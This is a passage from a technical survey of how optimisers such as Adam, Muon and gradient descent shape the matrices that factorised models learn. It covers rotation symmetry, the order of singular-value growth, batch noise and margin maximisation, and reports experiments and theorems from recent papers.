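| Scale of the steps | Respects the symmetry | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per entry (Adam) | No | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One per row | Yes | 0.461 | 9.0 |
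| One for both factors (scalar-Adam) | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Pooling over rows closes about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that 30% to the broken symmetry and the rest to unequal step sizes. The estimate is rough because the experiment used only three seeds and the row-pooled errors had a standard deviation of 0.11.

Having different scales within a row raises the recovery error, whichever coordinates those scales refer to, so the 30% does not mean that Adam happened to start in a bad coordinate system. On 12 sensing problems, Singh ran Adam from the original start and from four randomly rotated versions of it. The rotations changed the learned matrix by 33% of its norm on average, but they changed the mean recovery error by only −0.008, which is within the noise. A random Gaussian start has the same distribution after any rotation, so no coordinate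 system can be better for Adam on average.

Unequal scales also weaken the order in which singular values grow. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, work this out for balanced factors whose singular vectors lie along the coordinate axes. With two factors, a singular value σ with target μ follows

dσ/dt = 2√σ·sign(μ − σ)

under sign descent, so √σ grows at a constant speed. In the earlier example with targets 4 and 1 and a start of 10⁻⁶, both singular values reach 1 at about t = 1. The smaller one is then complete and the larger one is only a quarter of the way there. Under gradient flow, the smaller one had barely begun to grow when the larger reached half its target.

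But equal growth cannot be the full explanation. Muon follows the same equation whether or not the singular vectors lie along the axes, and it recovered the planted matrix almost exactly.

Adam and stochastic gradient descent also differ in a way that depends on coordinates when labels are noisy. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025), stochastic gradient descent near the minima reduces the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, whereas Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of its diagonal entries. Rotating the coordinates preserves the trace but can change Adam's sum. Adam's solutions generalised worse in deep matrix factorisation with label noise, but its bias towards sparsity helped in diagonal networks.

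### A symmetric method that does worse than Adam

Respecting the symmetry does not guarantee good recovery. Singh also tried an update that multiplies the gradient for U by (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹ and the gradient for V by (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹. It passes the test, but its best recovery error was 0.61, slightly worse than Adam's.

For balanced factors, the update makes a singular value σ grow at the rate 2gσ/(σ + λ), where g is the component of −R in its direction. When σ is well below λ, growth is proportional to σ, as in gradient descent on the factors. When σ is well above λ, the rate is about 2g regardless of σ, as in gradient descent on W itself, which has no preference for low rank. Consistent with this, reducing λ from 1 to 0.001 raised the error to between 0.85 and 0.88 at most learning rates.

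We can therefore use the test to determine whether the learned matrix depends on the coordinates of the factors. To determine which matrix the method learns, we also need to know how fast it grows small singular values relative to large ones.

### Completing hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral image records the brightness of each pixel at a hundred or more wavelengths. Singh arranged 2,000 pixels from each of four scenes as the rows of a matrix, with one column per wavelength. Singh then trained factors with 48 columns on a random subset of the entries, and stopped every method at the same training loss, 10⁻⁵, because a method that has fitted the data less closely can look better on held-out entries.

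If Adam's result differed from gradient descent's only because of Adam's finite steps, the difference would vanish at small learning rates. The table shows how far each learned matrix is from the gradient descent matrix, as a fraction of the gradient descent matrix's norm, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the lower of two sampling densities. The last column compares two gradient descent runs with different learning rates.

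| Scene | Adam | Scalar-Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 17.80% | 0.059% | 0.004% |
| Indian Pines | 17.48% | 0.045% | 0.017% |
| Pavia University | 6.85% | 0.004% | 0.009% |
| Salinas | 12.79% | 0.044% | 0.023% |

Scalar-Adam's distance kept shrinking as its learning rate fell, while Adam's levelled off and in most cases rose again.

When Singh chose learning rates by training loss alone, gradient descent had the lower held-out error on Indian Pines and Pavia University at both sampling densities. But when each method used the rate with the lowest held-out error, the ranking depended on the scene and density. For example, Adam's error was 11% lower on Salinas at the higher density, while gradient descent's was 7.6% lower on Pavia University in another comparison. The ranking by effective rank also depended on the scene. At the smallest learning rate in the four-scene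 comparison, Adam's effective rank was higher than gradient descent's on three scenes but lower on Botswana.

### Transformers that start as the same function

An attention head in a transformer scores pairs of tokens using two weight matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K. The scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so rotating both matrices together leaves the network's output unchanged.

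Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. One network in each pair started with rotated query and key matrices, and both saw the same data in the same order. As a control, other pairs differed only by a random perturbation of size 10⁻⁷.

With Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed by about 0.4% after a single step, roughly 10,000 times as much as in the control. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%. With stochastic gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error. With Muon, the rotated pairs drifted apart, but so did the control pairs, which suggests numerical instability rather than a broken symmetry.

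The rank gap also appeared in the change in W_QᵀW_K during training, which had a mean effective rank of 12.3 with stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 with scalar-Adam and 17.1 with Adam.

The effect on performance was small. Under Adam, the rotated pairs had nearly the same validation accuracy, and two larger networks trained on text ended with validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585. Averaging the weights of such a pair, after rotating one network to match the other as closely as possible, raised the held-out loss by 0.052, compared with 1.72 for independently initialised networks.

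Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a product BA to its frozen weights, has the same symmetry. After one step, the products from rotated adapters differed by 79% under Adam but were equal up to rounding error under the other three optimisers.

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) proposes adaptive methods that respect the symmetry in attention, whereas *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) removes the symmetry from the model by adding random query and value biases.

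### Rotating the data

Adam is also sensitive to rotations of the input data. These rotations change the coordinates the user supplies, whereas rotations of the factors do not. In the regression problem with x = [1, 2] and y = 1, sign descent from zero ended at (1/3, 1/3). If we first rotate the input to (√5, 0), the gradient has only one non-zero entry, so sign descent moves along the input. Rotating its solution back gives (0.2, 0.4), the same solution that gradient descent finds.

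DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, study a classification problem in the plane with two clusters of positive examples and one of negative examples. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Vasudeva and co-workers had already shown that a two-layer ReLU network learns a bent boundary close to the best one when trained with sign descent, but a straight line when trained with gradient descent.

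Rotating the data can reverse this advantage. DePavia and colleagues prove that for any rotation angle up to 45 degrees, there are cluster positions for which sign descent learns the same straight line, x₁ = −x₂. For these data, the two entries of each hidden unit's gradient always have the same sign, so every step moves the unit's weights along the diagonal (1, 1) in the same direction. Gradient descent's line rotates with the data. In an experiment with a rotation of less than six degrees, Adam and sign descent both learned a straight line farther from the best boundary than gradient descent's.

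DePavia and colleagues can restore the bent boundary by changing the coordinates of the parameters before training. They average the outer product of the gradient with itself over randomly sampled parameters and use the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as the new axes. These axes rotate with the data, so the predictions of any deterministic method that uses only gradients also rotate with the data. For Adam, the best results also required raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 3. Raising ε without changing the axes gave a nearly straight boundary even on the unrotated data.

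## How Muon learns a factorised matrix

Muon and gradient descent both respect the rotation symmetry of the factors, and both can recover a planted low-rank matrix, but they learn singular values in opposite orders. Gradient descent from a small initialisation finishes learning the largest first. Full-batch Muon grows all of them at the same rate, so the smallest reaches its target first. Noise from small batches can partly restore gradient descent's order. The order affects the final matrix only if the data do not determine it.

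### Equal growth

Consider a fully observed target, the loss ½‖UVᵀ − X\*‖², and an idealised Muon with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum. Suppose that the factors are balanced and that their singular vectors line up with each other and with those of the target. In suitable coordinates, U and V are then diagonal with the same entries aᵢ, the target is diagonal with entries μᵢ, and the gradient for U is diagonal with entries

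(aᵢ² − μᵢ)·aᵢ.

Orthogonalisation keeps the sign of each entry and sets its size to 1. Each aᵢ therefore moves towards √μᵢ at speed 1, however large or small aᵢ and μᵢ are. The singular values of the product are σᵢ = aᵢ², so they follow the law given earlier for sign descent:

dσ/dt = 2√σ·sign(μ − σ).

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) absorbs the factor of 2 into the unit of time, so √σ grows at rate ½. The results below use these units for the earlier example with targets 4 and 1 and a start of 10⁻⁶. Effective rank here means the entropy-based measure.

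| Time | First singular value (target 4) | Second singular value (target 1) | Loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 8.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.31 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.65 |

Training with Muon has no rank-one stage. The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.65, whereas under gradient flow it dropped to almost exactly 1 before rising to 1.65.

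Muon also avoids the long wait near zero. Making the initialisation a million times smaller roughly doubled the waiting times under gradient flow, but changed Muon's by about 0.002. Gradient flow is slow near the saddle at zero because the gradient is tiny there, while Muon's step has the same length everywhere.

Sabanayagam and Lucey show that with N factors, σ^(1/N) grows at a constant speed, so the time to reach a target μ is roughly proportional to μ^(1/N). With two factors, the target of 4 takes twice as long as the target of 1, but with three it takes only 1.6 times as long. Adding factors therefore brings the finishing times closer together under Muon, while it pushes them apart under gradient descent.

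Muon grows weak directions quickly, but it also quickly removes singular values that the target does not contain. With two factors, an unneeded singular value of 0.01 reaches zero at time 0.2 under Muon, whereas under gradient flow it decays like 1/t and never reaches zero.

Other matrix-based optimisers behave differently. In the same analysis, Shampoo starts out like gradient descent, but small singular values grow faster once its accumulated gradients dominate its scaling. K-FAC, which rescales gradients by an approximate curvature matrix, follows dσ/dt = N(μ − σ) without damping, so all singular values cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets in the same time, as in gradient descent on the matrix itself.

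### How the directions line up

The growth law assumes aligned directions, but the directions are not aligned at a random start. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) uses small solvable cases and simulations, rather than a general proof, to study how alignment arises.

If U and V have more columns than the target has rows, the factors mainly need to align with each other. In the simplest case, each factor is a single row, p or q, and the model predicts their inner product. While the prediction is too low, Muon moves p in the direction of q and q in the direction of p, both at unit speed. Each side of the parallelogram spanned by p and q therefore moves parallel to the other, which leaves its area, ‖p‖·‖q‖·sin θ, constant, where θ is the angle between p and q. When both vectors have grown tenfold, sin²θ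 has fallen by a factor of 10,000.

If the factors have few columns, Muon must instead find the target's leading directions. With a single column, orthogonalisation divides the gradient by its length, so near zero Muon follows the same path as power iteration, only faster. If the target has two eigenvalues with ratio s, the squared sine of the angle to the top eigenvector falls as t^(−2(1 − 1/s)). The exponent is −1.5 for eigenvalues 4 and 1, but −0.5 for 4 and 3.

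Simulations with 128 × 128 targets and factors of 32 or 512 columns closely matched these rates. Smaller initial weights made alignment finish earlier relative to the growth phase, as long as the step size was also small. If the first step is much larger than the initial weights, it sets the effective starting scale.

Rhee and colleagues used this analysis to align the factors in two steps. On a 25 × 25 problem with orthogonal initial factors of scale 10⁻⁴, a first step of size 10⁻⁴ makes U and V nearly equal. A second step of about 0.7 makes the initial weights negligible and aligns the product with the target. After that, they halve the step size at every step.

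### Balanced factors and oscillation

Once the directions are aligned, Muon changes the two factors by equal amounts. In a single direction with entries u and v, the difference u − v therefore stays constant, whereas gradient flow conserves u² − v². For whole matrices, Muon's conserved quantity is

√(UᵀU) − √(VᵀV).

This holds only after alignment, so it cannot explain why the factors align. Gradient flow's conservation law holds from the start.

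Both laws lead to balanced factors if training starts near zero. Suppose u = 0.03, v = 0.01 and the target is 4. Muon ends near (2.01, 1.99), and gradient flow ends closer to balance, near (2.0001, 1.9999). Rhee and colleagues tested three versions of Muon on three problem shapes. In eight of the nine combinations, the imbalance vanished as the initial factors were made smaller. The exception was a 50 × 20 target with noisy gradients and momentum. The product still reached the target, but one factor ended up larger than the other, however small the initial factors were. Rhee and colleagues suspect that noise slows the two factors by different amounts because the factors' gradients have different shapes.

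Because Muon's steps have a fixed length, it can oscillate around the solution without converging or diverging. With steps of 0.1, a factor entry with target 2 may jump between 1.95 and 2.05 forever, so that the singular value alternates between about 3.8 and 4.2. Halving the step size at every step makes the entry converge once it is within one step of its target, because the error then stays below the latest step size. A badly aligned start can cause a similar oscillation near zero. For example, steps of 2α from (−α, α) lead to (α, −α) and back.

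Fast escape from zero does not guarantee a lower final loss either. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) tuned each optimiser's learning rate separately on 100 × 100 problems and trained for up to 3,000 iterations. The table gives the final loss for some of their problems. The condition number is the ratio of the target's largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one.

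| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed, condition number 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | **2 × 10⁻¹³** | **2 × 10⁻¹³** |
| Fully observed, condition number 625 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | **3 × 10⁻⁷** | 0.13 |
| 20% of entries observed, condition number 25 | **1 × 10⁻¹³** | **1 × 10⁻¹³** | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% of entries observed, condition number 625 | **0.010** | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Non-negative factors with 10 columns | **2 × 10⁻⁹** | 0.006 | 0.48 |

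Muon's higher loss on fully observed targets may come from its fixed step length. Muon did best on most problems that require non-negative factors, though AdamW matched it on a smooth kernel matrix. In nearly all of the 19 settings, the optimisers ranked differently at a default learning rate of about 10⁻³ than at tuned rates. For matrix completion, the loss covers only the observed entries, so these results do not show which completion each optimiser found.

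### When the final matrix differs

When the target matrix is fully observed, only one product of the factors fits it best. Sabanayagam and Lucey note that different singular values partway through training are then temporary and are not evidence about the final solution. They can still matter if training stops early.

The order of learning can change the end point if the data leave the matrix undetermined. In the earlier problem with a single measurement, X fits if its eigenvalues satisfy p + 2q = 1. Starting from a small multiple of the identity, Muon grows p and q equally and stops at p = q = 1/3. This is the solution with the smallest spectral norm, and it has full rank. Gradient flow approaches the rank-one solution p = 0, q = 0.5.

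Yet Muon recovered the planted rank-3 matrix almost exactly in the sensing problem that Singh used. This is probably because, with many random measurements, the gradient resembles the difference between the current matrix and the planted one. If an unneeded direction grows, the gradient changes sign and Muon shrinks that direction. With a single measurement that has positive eigenvalues, the gradient never causes Muon to shrink p.

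Singh then added a dense component to the rank-3 target, with no row or column directions in common with it, and varied the component's share of the target's squared Frobenius norm. Over ten random seeds, Muon had a lower recovery error than gradient descent when this share was near zero, but a higher one once the share exceeded about 4%. The 95% interval for the crossover runs from about 2% to 6%. Adam did worse than both throughout.

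Growing weak directions early does little harm if the target lacks them, because Muon can remove them. If the target contains them but there are too few measurements to determine them, Muon probably fits them inaccurately.

### Tasks where the simple-first order matters

The sweep supports both sides of a dispute over whether equal growth helps. Vasudeva and co-workers had found that Muon generalises better when some classes are rare, because it learns weak components sooner. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) looked for tasks where the same property is harmful.

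Their clearest example is a linear network whose task amounts to matrix completion. The network has seven input sources and seven output channels, connected by a shared 64 × 64 hidden layer. Each source encodes the same four items in its own way, and the correct output depends only on the item. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. The whole network is therefore a matrix of 49 blocks with 14 observed, and a rank-4 solution fills in the rest.

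Stochastic gradient descent found such a solution and gave the right outputs for all 49 combinations. Muon without momentum fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Under gradient descent, a representation shared by many combinations receives more gradient and so grows faster than one used by a single combination, but orthogonalisation removes this advantage.

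In a second task, each training image contains a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also gives the label. Dragutinović and colleagues trained one convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent and another with Muon, then tested both on images in which the two cues disagree. The first network mostly followed the digit, and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. When the pixel was made bright enough to be the stronger cue, gradient descent learned it first, and Muon was more accurate on images without the pixel. Equal growth can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the strongest feature is the one that generalises.

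In the third task, each sequence moves around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer and no other nonlinear layers, on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With stochastic gradient descent, it predicted the unseen skip of −2 almost as well as the skip of 2. With Muon or Adam, it predicted −2 poorly. But gradient descent lost its advantage when they switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the usual feed-forward layers.

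### How small batches restore the order

Jacobs and Burkholz argue that equal growth is a property of full-batch training. Muon replaces each component of the gradient with its sign when the directions are aligned, and noise can flip that sign. The sign averages 0.08 when the component is one tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 0.68 when the two are equal, and 0.997 when the component is three times as large. Small components therefore produce average updates roughly proportional to their size, as in gradient descent.

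They model the noise as Gaussian with variance c²L, where L is the current loss. For two factors, the average dynamics are

dσ/dt = √σ·erf((μ − σ)/(c√(2L))),

where erf is the error function, which is close to linear near zero and levels off at ±1. No single error can exceed √(2L), so the argument of erf is never larger than 1/c. If c is large, erf is nearly linear throughout training. Apart from a speed factor common to all singular values, this gives

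dσ/dt = √σ·(μ − σ), with solution σ(t) = μ·tanh²(½√μ·t + b),

where b depends on the starting value. The Gaussian shape is not essential. Symmetric noise with infinite variance has the same effect, because the sign limits the influence of any single draw.

For targets 4 and 1, the larger singular value now leads only slightly. When it reaches half its target, the smaller one is at 0.17. At the same stage, the smaller value had already reached its target under full-batch Muon and had barely begun to grow under gradient flow. The separation increases with depth. With N factors, the power of σ is 1 − 1/N, which approaches 1, the power in the law for gradient flow on two factors.

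In a simulation with a 10 × 10 target of rank 5, full-batch Muon learned all five singular values together, while Muon with one example per step learned them largest first, in a clearer order than this formula suggests. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that real mini-batch noise has low rank, which their model does not account for.

The evidence on momentum is mixed. Rhee and colleagues trained on a 32 × 32 target with four random measurements per step. Without momentum, noise stalled the small singular values. The eight smallest of one factor ended at an average of 0.05, compared with 0.61 for full-batch training. With a momentum of 0.9 they reached 0.70, so the full-batch pattern returned. Jacobs and Burkholz, by contrast, report that the sequential order persists with momentum. The experiments differ in batch size and in the source of the noise. Since momentum averages the noise before orthogonalisation,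 the outcome presumably depends on how much noise remains. In the task with seven sources, however, Muon found a high-rank solution even without momentum and with batches of only 14 examples.

### Noise and the final solution

For diagonal networks, Jacobs and Burkholz also derive how noise changes the end point. If each weight is a product of N parameters that start near zero, it changes at a rate proportional to |wᵢ|^(1 − 1/N) times its gradient. This is a mirror flow, and its limit minimises

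Σᵢ |wᵢ|^(1 + 1/N).

The exponent is 3/2 for two factors and approaches 1 as depth grows, whereas gradient flow from a small initialisation favours the ℓ₁ norm at every depth. The end points are easy to compute for x = [1, 2] and y = 1.

| Method, from a start near zero | End point |
|---|---|
| Sign descent without noise | (0.333, 0.333) |
| Sign descent with strong noise, two factors | (0.111, 0.444) |
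| Sign descent with strong noise, three factors | (0.059, 0.471) |
| Gradient flow | (0, 0.5) |

With two factors, for example, the optimality conditions require √w to be a multiple of (1, 2), so w is a multiple of (1, 4).

An experiment with 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero true weights was consistent with this. At depth 20, full-batch sign descent fitted the data with a dense, inaccurate solution, while training on single examples or adding noise recovered the true weights. At depth 2, noise improved the solution but did not fully recover the true weights.

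### Batch size and rank in larger models

Jacobs and Burkholz then trained larger models with Muon at different batch sizes. In DeiT-small, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate tested. The effective rank of the product of query and key matrices was about 42% higher with the largest batches (6,144 images) than with the smallest (256 images). Smaller models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed the same trend.

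The effect was far weaker in a language model with 162 million parameters. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences raised the sum of the layers' effective ranks by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate increased with the batch size. Validation accuracy fell from 40.8% to 40.2% at the fixed learning rate and did not change when the learning rate increased.

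These comparisons do not isolate the effect of gradient noise. The language models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so a smaller batch also meant more steps, which can change the rank of the weights even without noise. A cleaner test would keep the batch size and the number of steps fixed and add noise to the gradients, as the experiment with diagonal networks did.

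## What carries over to nonlinear networks

The margin theorems extend to many nonlinear networks, but with a weaker conclusion. Gradient descent and related methods still tend towards a large margin in a particular norm, but they can converge to a direction whose margin is well below the maximum. There is less theory about test error, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

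A network with weights θ maps an input x to an output f(θ; x). The network is homogeneous if, for some fixed k, scaling all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ. Fully connected and convolutional networks have this property if they use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and have no bias terms. Their degree k is the number of layers, so doubling every weight of a three-layer network multiplies its output by 8.

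Scaling the weights never changes a predicted label, so only their direction matters, as in a linear model. The margin in a given norm is

γ(θ) = minₙ yₙf(θ; xₙ)/‖θ‖ᵏ,

and maximising it is equivalent to minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n. In a linear model these constraints are linear, so any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is optimal. With more layers the constraints are generally not convex, and a KKT point may be far from optimal.

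In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved that under gradient flow the soft margin, log(1/L(θ))/‖θ‖ᵏ, never decreases once the exponential loss L(θ) is below 1. A loss below 1 means that the network labels every training example correctly. The soft margin approaches the true margin as the weights grow.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, give a shorter proof that covers steepest descent in any norm, with infinitesimal steps. Let g be the gradient of the loss and sₙ the score of example n. The loss falls at the rate ‖g‖\*², while ‖θ‖ grows at most at the rate ‖g‖\*. Homogeneity implies ⟨θ, ∇sₙ⟩ = k·sₙ, so

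‖θ‖·‖g‖\* ≥ ⟨θ, −g⟩ = k·Σₙ exp(−sₙ)sₙ ≥ k·L·log(1/L).

Rearranging gives ‖g‖\*²/(L·log(1/L)) ≥ k‖g‖\*/‖θ‖. The left side is the growth rate of log log(1/L), and the right side is at least the growth rate of log ‖θ‖ᵏ, so the soft margin cannot fall.

A rising margin could still level off anywhere. For gradient flow, Lyu and Li's result about the KKT conditions, mentioned earlier, restricts where it can level off, and Tsilivis and colleagues extended that result to steepest descent in any norm. An earlier version of their theorem gave KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded coordinate descent and sign descent.

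For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li require small enough steps and a network whose output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU. For such networks, the KKT conditions mean that the limit direction is the maximum-margin solution of the linear problem we get by replacing the network with its linear approximation around that direction. The solution is optimal for the features that the network ended up with, though other features might have allowed a larger margin.

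Convergence is again slow. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate of 0.01, and after 10,000 epochs the margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover.

### Stationary points with small margins

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with a diagonal linear network, which computes Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ. The only training point is x = (1, 2), with a positive label, and gradient flow starts from u = v = (1, 0). As in the earlier classification example with UUᵀ, the coordinate that starts at zero stays at zero. The weights therefore keep their starting direction, which satisfies the KKT conditions.

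| Weights | Score | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| u = v = (1, 0), the limit direction | 1 | 2 |
| u = v = (0.949, 0.224), a nearby point | 1 | 1.9 |
| u = v = (0, 0.707), the optimum | 1 | **1** |

The limit is not even a local optimum, and its margin is half the maximum.

This example requires weights that start at exactly zero, but ReLU networks can also fail from random starts. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and is trained on the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with positive labels. If the first neuron is active on both inputs and the second on neither, the second never receives a gradient. The first must then fit both examples alone, which requires a squared weight norm of 8 to reach a score of 1 on each. Using one neuron per example would require only about 3.9. If the starting weights have uniformly random directions, this failure occurs in roughly 0.6% of runs. As the two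 inputs approach opposite directions, the gap between the two squared norms grows without bound, but starts that cause the failure become rarer.

Vardi and colleagues also identify networks where the limit is optimal. Gradient flow reaches the global maximum of the margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth, and in two-layer diagonal networks as long as no hidden neuron's incoming weights vanish in the limit. The guarantee for diagonal networks does not extend to three layers. For example, with x = (1, 1) and every weight starting at 1, a three-layer diagonal network keeps its two coordinates equal and needs a squared norm of 3.78 for a score of 1, while a single coordinate would need only 3.

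### Momentum, Muon and mixed optimisers

Momentum complicates the analysis because each step follows an average of past gradients. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that the KKT result still holds if the steps approach steepest descent over time.

This requires a decaying learning rate. If the rate is proportional to tᵃ, the weights grow at most like t^(a+1), and the scores of a k-layer network at most like t^(k(a+1)). Each example's gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−score), so its relative change per unit of time is of order t^(k(a+1)−1). For that change to vanish, a must be below 1/k − 1. The learning rate must therefore fall faster than 1/√t with two layers and faster than t^(−2/3) with three, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.

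| Optimiser | Norm that defines its margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | ℓ2 norm of all weights |
| Signum, or Adam with ε = 0 | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon with exact orthogonalisation | Largest spectral norm of any layer |
| Muon on matrices, Signum on other weights | The larger of the largest spectral norm and the largest absolute value among the other weights |
| Muon on matrices, Adam with ε = 0 on other weights | The same, with spectral norms multiplied by Adam's base learning rate and divided by Muon's |

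The last row is close to common practice, since many users of Muon train the non-matrix parameters with Adam. The implicit regulariser then depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. If Adam's rate is a tenth of Muon's, a spectral norm of 10 in a matrix trained with Muon counts as much as a single weight of size 1 trained with Adam.

The theorems cover training in continuous time with full-batch gradients. They also assume that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin, and that the network's output is continuously differentiable in the weights. Squared ReLU meets this last condition, but ordinary ReLU does not. For Adam, the theorem also requires β₁ ≤ β₂, a learning rate that never increases and an initial gradient with no zero entries.

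Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8), until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Over ten random seeds, gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Signum and Adam the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. ReLU networks followed the same pattern, although they appeared to violate the extra condition required for the theorem to apply to them. Four-layer networks that separated cats from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 gave similar results. In both experiments Signum reached a larger ℓ∞ margin than Adam, probably because it follows sign descent more closely.

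### Adam with a constant learning rate

Adam behaves differently when the learning rate is constant or decays slowly, as in many training runs. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses these schedules, again with ε = 0.

Each step multiplies Adam's running average of squared gradients by at least β₂, so it multiplies the square root of that average by at least √β₂. If the gradients shrink faster than the square root can, old gradients dominate the denominator and Adam's steps get smaller. If they shrink more slowly, the steps stay large and the scores rise faster, which makes the gradients shrink faster. The two effects balance when each step multiplies the loss by about √β₂. At β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps, for any learning rate proportional to tᵃ with a above 1/k − 1.

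| Exponent a of the learning rate | Range for three layers | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/k − 1 | Below −0.67 | ℓ∞ |
| From 1/k − 1 to 1/k − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | ℓ∞, if the gradient settles on a direction with no zero entries |
| Above 1/k − 1/2 | Above −0.17, including a constant rate | A weighted ℓ2 margin that depends on the run |

In the last case, early gradients permanently affect the relative sizes of the denominators. For each weight, the average of squared gradients, divided by β₂ᵗ, converges to a limit ωᵢ. Adam then becomes gradient descent with a fixed rescaling, as AdaGrad does on linear models, and its limit directions satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising Σᵢ √ωᵢ·θᵢ² under the margin constraints.

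No fixed norm can describe these limits. In a linear network with one neuron per layer, changing only the initialisation moves the limit direction continuously over a whole region, so a regulariser that made all these directions stationary would have to be constant. For wider linear networks, Gronich and Vardi rule out every non-constant convex regulariser, including the square of any norm.

The predictions were tested on three-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 MNIST images and five seeds. The ℓ∞ margin was largest when the learning rate decayed as t^(−0.7) and smallest when it was constant or nearly so. The order was the same with the default ε and an ordinary initialisation. Evidence from linear models that Adam resembles sign descent is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in deeper networks with a constant learning rate.

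### What a margin says about test error

In a fully connected ReLU network, the normalised ℓ2 margin is a lower bound on the distance one must move any training input to change its predicted label. Lyu and Li found that longer training noticeably increased this distance for both training and test images. A larger distance makes the network more robust to small perturbations, but does not necessarily make it more accurate on new examples.

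We also cannot rank optimisers by comparing their margins in different norms, because each optimiser tends to reach the largest margin in the norm its implicit bias favours. A lay summary of *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* links larger margins to better generalisation, but the paper's experiments compare margins, not test errors.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the link more directly by labelling Gaussian inputs with a sparse two-layer network and training wider networks on the labelled data. Coordinate descent, which favours a small ℓ1 norm and so suits a sparse target, produced more runs with good test accuracy than gradient descent or sign descent, but these runs did not always have the largest ℓ1 margin. They also trained some networks by gradient descent until they fitted the training data, then switched to coordinate descent. This helped only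 slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Much of coordinate descent's advantage must therefore arise before the phase that the margin theorems describe.

Comparisons of optimisers on real tasks have not produced a stable ranking either. Wilson and colleagues found early on that adaptive methods generalise worse, but this did not hold on CIFAR-10 once Choi and colleagues tuned Adam more thoroughly. The paired transformers described earlier also hardly differed in validation accuracy.

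### Features under corruption and transfer

Models that are equally accurate on their original task may have learned different things. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests trained models on corrupted inputs and new tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 11 million | 100 epochs of ImageNet | Muon, Adam, SGD |
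| ViT-S, an image transformer | 22 million | 300 epochs of ImageNet | Muon, Adam, SGD |
| GPT-2-style language models | 124 and 354 million | FineWeb text | Muon, Adam |

Models trained with Muon did best on corrupted images and text. They also did best on new tasks, both when Ruan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on an image model's frozen features and when they fine-tuned a whole language model. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's output had larger margins for Muon at nearly every layer, and the hidden states had a higher effective rank. In a simplified one-layer problem, Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon reaches a larger margin and a higher effective rank than Adam or gradient descent at the same training loss.

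The experiments measure the margins of classifiers of hidden states, so they do not test whether Muon maximises the spectral margin of the weights it trains. Each optimiser also had the same training budget, and Muon often trains faster, so part of its lead may come from fitting the data better. Comparing the optimisers at equal training loss would help show how much.

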